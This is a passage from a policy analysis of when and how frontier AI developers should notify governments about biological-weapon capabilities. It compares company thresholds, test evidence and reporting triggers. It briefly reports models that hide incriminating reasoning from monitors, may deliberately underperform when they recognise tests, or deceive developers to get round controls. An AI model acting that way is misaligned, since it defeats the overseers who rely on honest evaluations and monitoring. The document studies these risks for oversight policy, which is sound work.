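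| Anthropic, CB-1 (2026) | Significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make or obtain known weapons and use them | Filters on dangerous content and protection against theft | In version 2.2; not mentioned in the announcement of version 3 |
| Anthropic, CB-2 (revised May 2026) | Stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon | Stronger protections, some of which Anthropic only recommends for the whole industry | As for CB-1 |
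| Google DeepMind, CBRN uplift 1 (September 2025) | Give actors with low to medium resources enough help to add to expected harm on a severe scale | A reviewed safety case before release, and stronger security | Aims to inform authorities if the risk to public safety is material and unmitigated |
| Meta, High and Critical (February 2025) | High: significantly help towards a catastrophic attack. Critical: uniquely enable one | High: no release until Meta reduces the risk. Critical: development stops | No specific promise |
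| xAI (August 2025) | Answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions, including on biology | A condition for release | Would tell law enforcement about an imminent threat |

xAI's line differs from the others because it measures refusals. A model could satisfy it while knowing exactly how to help with a weapon, as long as it usually declined. That is relevant to the safety of the product, but a government worried about theft would learn little from it.

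OpenAI's High threshold compares a model with the tools available in 2021. Because this baseline is fixed, all the help that AI has added since then counts, even if each new model adds little to the last. But OpenAI may lower its safeguards if a rival releases a model with High or Critical abilities and weaker safeguards. It would have to announce the change, stay more protective than the rival and judge that the change didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk.

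The wording also doesn't specify how many novices must succeed. ailabwatch objected in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the High threshold could refer to 0.01% of novices or to all of them. In Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, about 5% of the people with AI finished the core tasks, and a similar share finished them without it. If a future trial found 5% with AI and 1% without, OpenAI could argue either that the model had reached High or that it hadn't.

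Until May 2026, Anthropic's CB-2 threshold concerned help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", according to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* on ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes in companies' terms. Now a model has to be able to replace world-leading specialists from start to finish. Anthropic describes this as a clarification, but it could change which models meet the threshold. An AI that greatly speeds up a competent team but can't replace its best scientist fits the old wording better than the new one. If a law made companies report when they crossed their own thresholds, a company could delay reporting by rewording the threshold.

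Few of the frameworks promise to tell a government anything. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025, had the clearest promise, which was to notify a relevant part of the US government if a model needed protections above the company's standard level. Anthropic's public explanations don't make clear whether that promise still applies. The announcement of version 3.0 describes public risk reports, safety roadmaps and outside reviewers, but not a notice to the government, and Anthropic's online change log (2026) doesn't mention the promise either. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since 8 July, has sections on risk reports, external review and governance, but none of its headings refers to notifying a government. Public reports can also inform officials, but they are redacted and published on the company's schedule. Companies' legal duties are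 separate from these frameworks.

### Karnofsky's tripwires

Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic, wrote his paper in December 2024, when three leading companies had published detailed thresholds without explaining how they had chosen them. He called such thresholds tripwires and proposed that a good one should cover an ability that could plausibly cause enormous harm and might arrive fairly soon. The precautions should also be difficult enough to need advance planning. If a precaution is quick and cheap, he argued, developers can simply take it as soon as the risk seems at all plausible.

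He suggested two tripwires for chemical and biological weapons. A model would cross the basic one if it could advise a college-educated person as well as a human expert, giving that person a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. It would cross the advanced one if it could raise several moderately resourced state programmes to the level of a top team of experts in 2023. Anthropic added a threshold for state programmes to its policy three months later.

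The more original part of the paper connected each tripwire to a test. Karnofsky proposed describing a "limit eval", the hardest test anyone could in principle run within a year or so. In the limit eval for the basic tripwire, an AI would guide an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as making the weapon. He cited the Nth Country Experiment as a precedent for testing people in this way. In that experiment, the Lawrence Livermore laboratory asked physicists who had just finished their doctorates to design a nuclear weapon without classified information.

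Evaluators could then look for cheaper tests of skills that the limit eval requires. If a model can't recognise common laboratory mistakes, it probably can't guide an amateur past them, so nobody needs to run the expensive test. Of the published studies, Hong and colleagues' trial comes closest to a biological limit eval, although it split the work into separate tasks and provided the laboratory. Its result gave stronger reassurance about mid-2025 models than a written test could have.

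A model that passed even the limit eval might not be dangerous in the real world. Karnofsky argued that developers should still assume a strong possibility that it was, because they would have no practical way left to check.

### Proving that a model has crossed

Proving that a model has crossed a threshold is much harder than proving that it hasn't. Making a biological weapon takes many steps, so a clear failure to help with one essential step can show that a model doesn't enable the whole process. To prove that a model does, a developer would need evidence about nearly every step, including the laboratory work, and nobody can run the complete test because it would mean making a weapon. OpenAI acknowledges in its governance framework that some tests can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but that a model that passes them hasn't necessarily reached it.

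Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has crossed a threshold. Every model above the threshold would pass a certain test, and so would half the models below it. If the model fails, the probability drops to zero. If it passes, Bayes' rule gives

0.10 ÷ (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.5) ≈ 18%

As models improve, more of those below the threshold also pass the test. Once 90% of them do, a pass raises the probability that a model is above the threshold only to about 11%, so the test is almost useless.

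In practice a failure is less conclusive than this. The evaluators may not have drawn out the model's full ability, which is why OpenAI treats any single measurement as a lower bound on what the model can do. An attacker might also get the missing step from somewhere else, such as a second model, a design tool or a trained colleague. The model could then contribute a lot to an attack it couldn't have guided alone. A fair denial therefore requires evidence both that the model lacks an essential skill and that its likely users would lack it too.

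The wording of a legal duty decides who bears the burden of proof. If a developer must report only a model that *has* crossed a threshold, it can almost always avoid reporting by pointing to something that hasn't been shown. A company that runs few tests is the least likely to have to report, because it never has proof. Requiring a report whenever the developer *cannot rule out* a crossing makes careful testing worth paying for, because the company then needs good evidence that the model can't help with a necessary step to avoid reporting.

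### Claude Opus 4 and "cannot rule out"

Anthropic applied the second standard to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. In the company's planning trial, the model gave an uplift of 2.53 times over the internet alone, well below the five times that marks significant additional risk. Anthropic still switched on its stronger protections as a precaution, because the model's knowledge had improved so much that the company couldn't clearly rule out the danger.

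The five-times mark may have been impossible to reach. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, a review for Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) point out that the internet group had scored 25%. Five times that is 125%. Anthropic hadn't published the range of possible scores, but if the maximum was 100%, no model could have reached the mark. A developer that used such a test and had to report only proven crossings would never have had to report anything.

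Ho and Berg examined what eight companies had published about their biological tests. They found nothing from xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek. Anthropic described ten evaluations for Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI described four for o3 and o4-mini. Google DeepMind and Meta had published less.

Automatically marked question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Models mostly scored below human experts in early 2023 but had since clearly overtaken them on most of these sets. Of the three sets that companies used most, only the Virology Capabilities Test still had much room for higher scores. Ho and Berg also considered it the most informative, because it tests practical knowledge. In one of the other sets, the model had to find mistakes deliberately added to published laboratory instructions, although a real attacker could read the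 correct version.

Outsiders could not judge most of the remaining tests, because companies had left out details such as how they scored the answers or how hard they had tried to draw out the model's abilities. Some secrecy makes sense, since publishing a test in detail could help an attacker, but Ho and Berg doubted that this explained every omission. Companies also have a reason to test lightly, because a worrying result means extra safeguards and delay. Each company uses its own private tests, so outsiders rarely know how one company's model would do on another's. A government agency with access to the details could make that comparison.

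The review concluded that the tests didn't provide strong evidence that AI could enable amateurs to make biological weapons, but that Anthropic was largely justified in taking precautions. These findings are compatible because poor scores would have been good evidence of safety, and Anthropic's models no longer scored poorly.

The trouble with "cannot rule out" is that it may soon apply to every frontier model. By February 2026, Anthropic's models were passing most of the biological tests the company could run quickly. When it released version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic (2026) said that it could no longer argue strongly that the risk from a given model was low, but that the tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high. It called this a "zone of ambiguity". The company had supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models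 were available by the time the trial ended.

Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but uncertainty about whether a model had crossed one made a weak case for that, especially if the precautions were expensive. The company could respond to the doubt with filters and better security on its own models, but the protections it had sketched for more dangerous models might be impossible without help from other companies and governments. Under version 3, it therefore separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

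### GPT-6 Astra reaches the top threshold

OpenAI declared that GPT-6 Astra had crossed its highest threshold, Critical, for hacking rather than biology. A model is Critical in this area if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

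OpenAI first made the weaker claim, that it couldn't rule out the Critical level for Astra. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, says the company had reached that conclusion the night before. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security rules, began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, and said it would work with government agencies and selected safety organisations to test it.

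Over the next three and a half weeks, OpenAI gathered enough evidence for the stronger claim. Astra scored 100% on a public test of exploiting known software flaws, but some of the answers may have been in its training data, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra did far better on it than the previous model, and found and used two flaws that nobody had known about. In separate work with experts, it discovered unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. On 1 September, OpenAI declared that Astra was its first model to meet the Critical threshold.

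Biology has no equivalent of this evidence. A hacking test can use real software on an isolated computer, and the company can then tell the software's owners what to fix. The corresponding test for a novel biological agent would require someone to make the agent. OpenAI went from "cannot rule out" to a firm finding in 25 days, while Anthropic was still in doubt about biology nine months after Claude Opus 4. If a model reached the Critical level in biology, its developer might never have the kind of proof that OpenAI had for Astra.

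OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, two days after the declaration. The framework calls for a halt to development at the Critical level only until the company has specified adequate safeguards, and OpenAI judged that it had done so. In the 2025 version, OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached this level. On 18 August, when Astra was already suspected of reaching it, OpenAI still described that update as a future step, so it worked out part of how to handle a Critical model after it already had one.

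OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that the company also warned its safeguards might mistakenly stop legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security. A small group of testers got access to the most advanced hacking abilities first.

One of the safeguards had also become less reliable. OpenAI monitors the model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but its *Safety overview* (2026) discloses that Astra could control that reasoning better than its predecessor and was less likely to write down anything incriminating. This finding came largely from tests in which OpenAI had told the model to evade the monitors. Without such instructions, Astra broke safety restrictions less often than the earlier model. Even so, OpenAI itself set the threshold,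 ran most of the tests, judged the safeguards and sold the product. An outside agency with early access could have checked before the release whether the remaining risk was acceptable.

### Reporting before stopping

Astra also shows why the threshold for reporting a concern should be well below the threshold for abandoning a model. OpenAI announced its suspicion when the evidence was strong enough to justify telling people but too weak to justify giving up the model.

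The reason is the cost of being wrong. Let q be the probability that a model has a dangerous ability, F the cost of acting when it doesn't, and M the cost of failing to act when it does. Acting is worthwhile when

q > F ÷ (F + M)

Suppose that stopping a harmless model would cost $1 billion and failing to stop a dangerous one would cost $4 billion on average. The developer should stop when q, the probability that the model is dangerous, is above 20%. If a needless report would cost $1 million and failing to report a dangerous model would lose $99 million worth of preparation, the developer should report when q is above 1%. These figures are invented, but the threshold will be lower for reporting than for stopping whenever the ratio of the cost of a false alarm to the cost of a missed danger is lower for reporting. Karnofsky's point about cheap precautions also supports a low threshold for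 reporting, since a short report is one of the cheapest precautions.

OpenAI calls for safeguards when a model reaches its High threshold and a halt when one reaches its Critical threshold. Anthropic went further in a different area, the automation of AI research. In February 2026 it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed the relevant threshold, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it liked. It had already promised to write a sabotage risk report for every future model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, so the reports don't depend on settling whether a model has crossed the threshold.

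If the line is so low that every new frontier model is above it, each notice carries less information, and an overworked agency may stop reading them carefully. The line would have to distinguish models that can do something new from those that only match earlier ones. A developer could report when it first can't rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, and again when a later model does markedly better on the tests that are still difficult or removes an obstacle that an earlier report relied on. In biology, that obstacle might be a model's inability to help novices with laboratory work, and only a new trial could properly check whether a later model had removed it.

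Under such a rule, Anthropic would have reported Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 without having to prove that anyone could make a weapon with it. OpenAI would have reported Astra's hacking ability by 7 August. It would also have reported Astra's ability in biology, which it rated High, but that rating would not have required OpenAI to stop.

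## When should the notice be due, and what should it say?

Even if everyone agreed on which abilities to report, they would still have to choose a deadline. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) list in detail what developers could tell governments about their models but leave the timing open. They ask whether a report should be due a set number of days before or after release, or whenever a model crosses a threshold, and whether governments should hear on a different schedule from other companies.

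The table compares six possible triggers.

| Trigger | Warning before release | Cost to the developer | How a developer could dodge it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan to train | The whole of training and testing, probably several months | Little paperwork, but rivals would value the dates and budget | Add abilities to an existing model instead of starting a new one |
| Forecast of crossing a threshold | Nearly as much | Some analysis, and embarrassment if the forecast is wrong | Forecast low |
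| Test result during training | Weeks: 27 days for Astra's hacking ability | False alarms, and time spent explaining early results | Test late or lightly |
| Internal deployment | Six weeks for Claude Mythos Preview, about six months for GPT-4 | Delays to the company's own work, if the notice has to come first | Call the use "testing", or improve the model in small steps |
| Public release | None | Extra work in the busiest weeks | Never release the model, or give it only to partners |
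| Fixed calendar | A matter of luck, and often none | Predictable and fairly low | Start using a new model just after a report |

### Plans, forecasts and early tests

Notifying a government when a company plans to train a model gives the government the most time. Belfield points out that officials could also check the parts of the plan against each other. Researchers can roughly predict how well a model will perform from the computation and data used to train it, so the company's figures for dates, computing power, data and expected ability should be consistent. If they aren't, officials can ask why. He also wants the company to say in advance who will test the model and how many weeks they will have. Testing bodies could then keep staff free, and anyone could check later whether the company had done what it said.

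A training plan contains little about biology unless the company is using biological data. It also misses abilities added later, since a company can greatly improve an existing model with further training without starting the kind of large run that a planning notice covers. A rival that learned the dates and computing budget could also guess when the model would come out and how much it had cost. Belfield would therefore weigh each item separately and give some only to the government.

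A forecast is more useful to a biosecurity official than a plan, because the company has to state whether it expects the model to approach a threshold. But a company has reasons to forecast low, and nobody can prove that a wrong forecast was dishonest. An agency could compare each company's forecasts with its later test results. If a company's forecasts were always too low over several models, it would be hard to believe.

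Test results are the first real evidence. OpenAI's August 2026 announcement about Astra's hacking ability rested on what the company called a preliminary assessment, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Requiring notice at that stage would have given 27 days' warning before release, compared with two days if notice had been due only at the firm finding OpenAI published on 1 September.

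A developer can avoid this trigger by testing late or not testing thoroughly. A rule could limit this by specifying when tests must happen, for example at set points during training. The extra tests would use some computing power and staff time, and they would produce more false alarms, because an unfinished model may behave differently from the one the company releases.

### When staff start using the model

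The period between first internal use and release varies a lot. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), gives three examples. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before launch. Anthropic used an early version of Claude Mythos Preview internally from 24 February 2026 and announced the model six weeks later, on 7 April. Outside testers had three weeks with GPT-5, although OpenAI's own testing may have gone on for longer. The guide finds that the period has generally become shorter, so a notice at internal deployment now gives less warning than it once would have.

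It's also hard to say when internal deployment begins. Developers use many short-lived versions of a model, and staff may be trying one version while others are still in training. Each change can be too small to report, even when the changes together produce a much riskier system. A company could truthfully say that there was no particular day on which it deployed a new model.

Requiring notice before internal use would delay research as well as products, but a short check is feasible. Delaney and colleagues note that Anthropic carried out a 24-hour review before deploying Mythos Preview internally. The review included looking for signs that the model was deliberately underperforming in tests of dangerous abilities.

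### The trouble with release dates

In *Attaching requirements to model releases has…*, an August 2025 post for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, Greenblatt argues that it would be a mistake for lawmakers to attach new duties to model releases. Doing so would be convenient because companies already publish safety results when they release a model.

His first reason is that companies are often in a great rush to release, and a release is already complicated. If a report has to be finished first, staff will finish it on time even if that makes it much worse. Safety researchers will also spend the weeks before release rushing to write it when they could be doing something more useful.

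Second, he thinks most of the risk from AI probably comes from use inside the company. By the release date, staff have usually been using the model for some time, and someone could already have stolen it. A rule about releases may also encourage people to think that a model is safe as long as it stays internal. The rule also misses models that the company never releases, which matters most if those are far more capable than the public ones. It could even encourage companies to keep strong models to themselves, since they could then avoid giving notice.

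Greenblatt would prefer a report every quarter or, failing that, within a set period after each release, such as a month. He would also require the next quarterly report to cover any unreleased model that is clearly more capable than the company's public models and has been in internal use for longer than a set period. To reduce the burden of this rule, lawmakers could apply it only to models above some absolute level of capability and let the company wait a few months before disclosing the information.

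He considers requiring notice before every internal deployment, but rejects the idea. It would make the rush worse, because companies start using new versions internally more often than they release them. The rules would also have to become more complicated as methods of training and internal use became more complicated. Companies would resist revealing unreleased models, especially if their rivals didn't have to.

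The main disadvantage of a calendar is that a report may not fall due in time. Mythos Preview was in internal use for 42 days before Anthropic announced it. If reports are due every 91 days, and the start of internal use has nothing to do with the reporting dates, the chance that one falls due in that period is

42 ÷ 91 ≈ 46%

With a report every six months, the chance is about 23%. If Greenblatt's set period for unreleased models were 30 days, a report would have to cover Mythos Preview only if it fell in the last 12 of the model's 42 days, and the chance with quarterly reports would fall to 13%. A company could reduce the chance to zero by choosing its report dates carefully.

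Greenblatt accepts that reports on a fixed schedule won't always come before the risk from a particular model begins. He argues that if each model is only a little more capable than the last, the report on the last one is reasonable evidence about the next. For this to work, safeguards need some margin, ideally enough to cover any model the company has a reasonable chance of training in the next six months. He grants that this would stop working if progress became much faster, and that reports would then have to be more frequent.

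Some of his objections are weaker for a private notice about biology. He was writing mainly about information for the public, and a company has less to fear from describing an unreleased product privately to an agency. His worry about internal use also applies less to biology, since most people who might misuse a model's biological knowledge are outside the company.

His point about rushing applies to any notice that a company must finish before it can do something else. A deadline a few days after the event would avoid much of the problem, as long as nothing has to wait for the notice.

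### Reporting before the dangerous model exists

In *The Closing Window* (August 2026), Barnett argues that governments should learn about AI development much earlier. He wants them to require reports on AI capabilities, incidents and stocks of AI chips, and to protect employees who raise concerns. They could go further by using outside audits, interviewing researchers and stationing inspectors permanently at AI companies, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does at power stations.

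His case depends on how much harder it is to control a model once it exists. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips, and few places have that many. The finished model can run on only a few of them. Training also creates many copies of the model, because the work is spread across many chips and developers save intermediate versions.

Barnett adds that there may be no clear sign when it is becoming too late. Nobody knows exactly what a system will be able to do before someone trains it, or how to measure whether it could lead to catastrophe. He concludes that governments should act early rather than wait for better evidence.

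The same uncertainty makes very early notices less informative. If nobody can predict a model's abilities, officials can learn from a report before training who is training a large model, where and with what data, but not whether the model will help anyone make a biological weapon. Barnett concedes that tests often miss important abilities and that their results are hard to turn into a level of risk.

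How much this matters depends on what the government wants to do. A government that might forbid training has to know about it beforehand, and Barnett's argument for that is strong. But one that wants to test the model, brief health officials or tighten DNA screening can still do so after training, so for those purposes it is worth waiting for a test result.

### Calendars with exceptions

Anthropic (2026) proposed a mixture of triggers in its June framework for governments, written mainly for the United States. The largest developers would publish a risk report at least every six months. Each report would assess the danger that remains after safeguards, both for all the models a company offers to outsiders and for any substantially riskier models it uses internally. Anthropic wants readers of the public version to reach a similar conclusion about the risk as they would if they had all the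 company's information. It says more frequent reports may be necessary if progress accelerates.

Two events would require something sooner. When a company made a model generally available, it would publish a system card if the model was materially more capable in one of the four risk areas, including biological weapons, or had materially weaker safeguards than a comparable earlier model. The company would also report a "critical safety incident" to an agency within 15 days of discovering it. Such incidents include:

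- theft of a model, or malicious changes to it
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises the risk

This list does not include discovering that a model can help make a biological weapon. If a company found such an ability in an unreleased model the day after publishing a risk report, it could wait almost six months to disclose it, as long as it kept the model internal or gave it only to selected partners. Mythos Preview went only to partners, so the duty to publish a system card would not have applied to it, although Anthropic published one anyway.

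The framework also applies only to developers that use more than 10²⁵ operations to train a model and have a large AI business, with yearly AI revenue above $500 million or a yearly AI research budget above $1 billion. A university laboratory with a powerful biological design tool would meet neither condition. Anthropic suggests lawmakers might eventually add a threshold based on capabilities, because dangerous models may become cheaper to train.

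Delaney and colleagues propose a faster schedule for internal models. The developer asks three questions:

1. Is the system riskier than anything the company has released, because it is more capable, has fewer safeguards or comes from a new kind of training that makes its behaviour harder to predict?
2. If so, does it undermine the argument in the last report that internal use was safe? The company then has 14 days to send the regulator an update, which can be short if only part of the argument has changed.
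3. If not, have three months passed since the last report? A routine report is then due, in case many small changes have added up to a large one.

If Anthropic had followed this schedule from the first day of internal use, its report on Mythos Preview would have been due by 10 March 2026, four weeks before the announcement. If a model were used internally for only three weeks, the regulator might get one week's warning. So two weeks is rather long for a first notice about biology, though reasonable for a full report.

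For biology, the best trigger for a notice is probably the first test result, at any stage, that leaves a developer unable to rule out that its model has crossed the threshold. The developer would have a few days to send a short notice and could keep working in the meantime. A quarterly report would make it harder to hide an ability by improving a model gradually, and a notice of planned training would help officials get testers ready. None of this would catch a company that avoids testing, so the rule would also have to specify when tests take place.

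### The contents of a biological notice

Kolt and colleagues give examples of the biological information that developers could report. Delaney and colleagues concentrate on misbehaving AI systems and on employees who might misuse or steal a model, so their advice on access and security is more detailed. Together, the two papers suggest that a useful notice would contain:

- **The model and its status.** Which version the company tested, who is using it, and when the company expects to release it.
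- **Biological training.** What biological data the model learned from, and whether the company trained it for particular biological tasks or to operate specialist tools.
- **Test results.** Scores with and without safeguards, next to those of human experts, models that are already public, and people working without AI.
- **How the company tested it.** Who ran the tests, what tools the model had, whether anyone gave it extra training, and how hard the testers tried to bring out its abilities.
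- **Safeguards.** What the model refuses, what the filters block, how both perform under deliberate attack, and how the company checks users who want access to sensitive abilities.
- **Access and security.** How many people can use the model, how many can reach its parameters, and how many can use versions without refusal training.
- **Doubts.** The best arguments against the company's own conclusion, how uncertain the results are, and why any expected test is missing.

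As with Reflection's Beam, an agency would need a comparison with no AI as well as one with an existing model. Delaney and colleagues cite a trial of Mythos Preview that made both comparisons. One group worked on a virology protocol with a version of the model that had no safeguards, another used the older Claude Opus 4.6, and a third worked without AI. Anthropic published the trial in the model's system card in April 2026, so some studies of this kind can fit into a short development schedule.

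The notice should leave out anything that would help an attacker more than it would help an official. An official deciding whether to begin government testing needs to know that a model outperformed experts at solving laboratory problems, but doesn't need the questions, the model's answers or the method someone used to defeat its safeguards. Kolt and colleagues warn that criminals could intercept this kind of information or that its intended recipients could misuse it, and suggest that developers might disclose dangerous abilities to only some of the participating government bodies.

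This conflicts with the aim of letting others check the results. Delaney and colleagues want a technical annex with the prompts, software and scoring rules, because an agency can't repeat a test without them. The developer could send this annex separately to the few people who will run the tests. Delaney and colleagues also advise putting details about staff vetting and access controls in a confidential annex, since a malicious employee could use them as a guide. They suggest that companies consider how a misbehaving AI system, as well as a person, might use the information when deciding what to cut from the public summary.

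Different readers also need different parts of the notice. Kolt and colleagues would give details of training and commercial plans only to governments, but share information about risks and safeguards with independent experts and with other developers that contribute their own reports. That could help a rival find a reported weakness in its own model without learning how the first company built its model.

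### Twenty-two days with GPT-6.2 Astra

A test of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra gives some idea of what outsiders can learn in three weeks. The three-week figure is based on dates in SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days before release |
|---|---|---|
| 26 October | SecureBio gets access | 22 |
| 30 October | SecureBio delivers its first findings | 18 |
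| 6 November | OpenAI supplies updated versions | 11 |
| 13 November | SecureBio delivers its final report | 4 |
| 17 November | OpenAI releases the model | 0 |

SecureBio tested several versions of the same underlying model, which OpenAI supplied. One had its biological filters switched off, one had neither the filters nor the model's own biological safeguards, and the others had every protection switched on.

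GPT-6.2 Astra's biological abilities had changed little. It scored about 61% on the questions it answered in the Virology Capabilities Test, roughly three percentage points above GPT-6 Astra. It improved modestly on a test about human pathogens but did worse on molecular biology and on very specialised questions. Another test measured whether an AI agent could evade the screening that DNA companies use to catch dangerous orders. Without protections, the model scored 69.8%, compared with 72.8% for its predecessor.

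But its safeguards had become much weaker. With the filters off, earlier pre-release models had refused every request in the screening test, while the first version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1%. SecureBio reported this to OpenAI, which supplied an updated version that refused them all. The fully protected versions had blocked every request throughout, so ordinary users would probably not have got this help even without the update. But an attacker might get past the filters, and a company can switch them off for customers it trusts.

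Greenblatt's calendar relies on the last model's report. His assumption held for ability, which changed by a few points between one model and the next, but refusals fell from 100% to about 2%, which is evidence against relying on that report. A notice that depended only on new abilities would also have missed the fall in refusals. Anthropic's framework and the IAPS guide both allow for this by treating weaker safeguards as a reason to report.

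The test also shows why a developer should update its first notice. If OpenAI had sent the first findings to an agency on 30 October, officials would have had 18 days before the release, but the main warning would have been out of date within about a week. If they had received only the final results, they might have learned that the updated model refused everything, but not how badly the first version had failed. An agency needs both sets of results to judge how reliable the safeguards are.

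Twenty-two days were enough to run existing tests, find a serious fault and check the correction. SecureBio had only one week with GPT-5.5 in April, and described its results on longer, multi-step tasks as less conclusive than those on written questions.

There was no time for a laboratory trial like Hong and colleagues'. SecureBio delivered its final report on a Friday and OpenAI released the model the following Tuesday, which left little time to act on the report. The public had to wait until the day of release for OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), and until 2 December, 15 days later, for SecureBio's summary.

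More days of the same tests might not have shown how far to trust the scores. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi points out that OpenAI found the model showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it was being tested. OpenAI rated the model High in biology, below Critical. thezvi doubts that it deserved a Critical rating, but worries that it might have underperformed on purpose.

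Three weeks is also too short to develop a difficult new test. UK AISI spent five months building its hardest hacking test, a simulated company network, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts. If a biological test took as long, an agency that started when SecureBio got access would have done about a seventh of the work by release day.

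## What are governments told today?

Governments mostly learn about frontier models when a company agrees to tell them something or to let them test. SecureBio's 22 days of access to GPT-6.2 Astra were also OpenAI's choice, as no law required it. For a while, though, the United States required companies to report what their tests had found, and the rule listed biological weapons first among the dangers.

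### The reporting rule of 2023

President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industries that matter to national defence. A company had to report if it was developing, or had shown that it intended to develop, a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower.

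The reports had to cover the company's training plans, its protection against theft, who held the finished parameters, and the results of its safety tests. The order required government scientists to write standards for such tests. Until those standards were written, the order's own list of subjects applied, starting with whether a model made it easier for people outside governments to develop, obtain and use biological weapons.

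The order therefore required developers to report both planned training runs and test results. Its lower threshold for biology also covered tools that current laws in California and the European Union do not. For example, the protein-design model ESM3 exceeded that threshold by a factor of ten.

But a company only had to report the results of tests it had chosen to run, so one that skipped the biology tests had no biology results to report. The general threshold was also high for its time. Outsiders estimated that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the threshold, so in 2024 the rule probably applied mostly to models that companies were still planning or training.

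In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring AI companies to report quarterly. It hadn't finished the rule when President Trump revoked the executive order behind it on 20 January 2025. The reports that companies did submit stayed private, so outsiders can't judge whether officials learned anything useful from them.

### Testing by agreement

The US government now gets much of its pre-release information about AI models through CAISI's agreements with companies. The agency, then called the US AI Safety Institute, signed the first two with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. In May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. By then it had run more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Companies also give it versions with weaker safeguards, and the new agreements allow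 testing in classified settings. Classified testing matters in biology because some of the best test questions would be dangerous to publish.

The agreements cover biology, at least in principle. In late 2024 the agency and its British counterpart published joint tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, both covering biology and hacking. When the Commerce Department renamed the agency CAISI in June 2025, it listed biosecurity and chemical weapons among the risks the agency should examine. It is harder to tell how much biology the agency still tests, because the figure of 40 evaluations doesn't show how many concerned biology, and by November 2026 the agency had stopped publishing its research.

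President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 tried to make early access more regular. According to MeriTalk, developers can voluntarily give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, so officials could see some models well before the public does. If Anthropic had given the full 30 days for Claude Mythos Preview, announced on 7 April, officials could have started testing on 8 March, 12 days after the company's staff began using the model.

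However, the order seems to be mainly about hacking. Jonathan Tam, of the law firm Baker McKenzie, describes the result as a framework for government cybersecurity evaluations. Officials who had a model for a cybersecurity evaluation could ask about biology too, but a model that was unusually capable only in biology might never enter the scheme.

In September 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord with Trump. It is voluntary and relies largely on internal and external auditors to assess safety, according to *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (AP, 2026). In October the White House unveiled a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, according to *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). The Force has given frontier developers until 31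 December to hire external safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

The accord reportedly covers safety in general rather than biology or hacking. Auditors could still improve what governments learn, because they would check from outside the company whether it had run the tests it claimed. But an auditor normally reports to the client that hired it, and a voluntary accord can't force the client to tell the US government about a worrying result.

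Britain has no law requiring access either. When the government renamed UK AISI in February 2025, it listed chemical and biological weapons among the institute's main concerns. But the institute's reported work on OpenAI's latest models has mostly been about hacking and about monitoring a model's reasoning. The companies decide what it can test and for how long, which is why it had too little time to finish testing GPT-6 Astra.

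### American state laws

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires most of the leading American developers to publish a report on each new frontier model by the day they release it. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must include a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks.

Developers must also report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must alert the police or another public-safety authority within 24 hours.

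SB 53's list of incidents resembles the one in Anthropic's June 2026 framework, except that the theft of a model counts only if it results in death or injury. If someone stole a model that helps people make biological weapons, the developer wouldn't have to report the theft as an incident until somebody was hurt. Discovering that a model has such an ability doesn't count as an incident.

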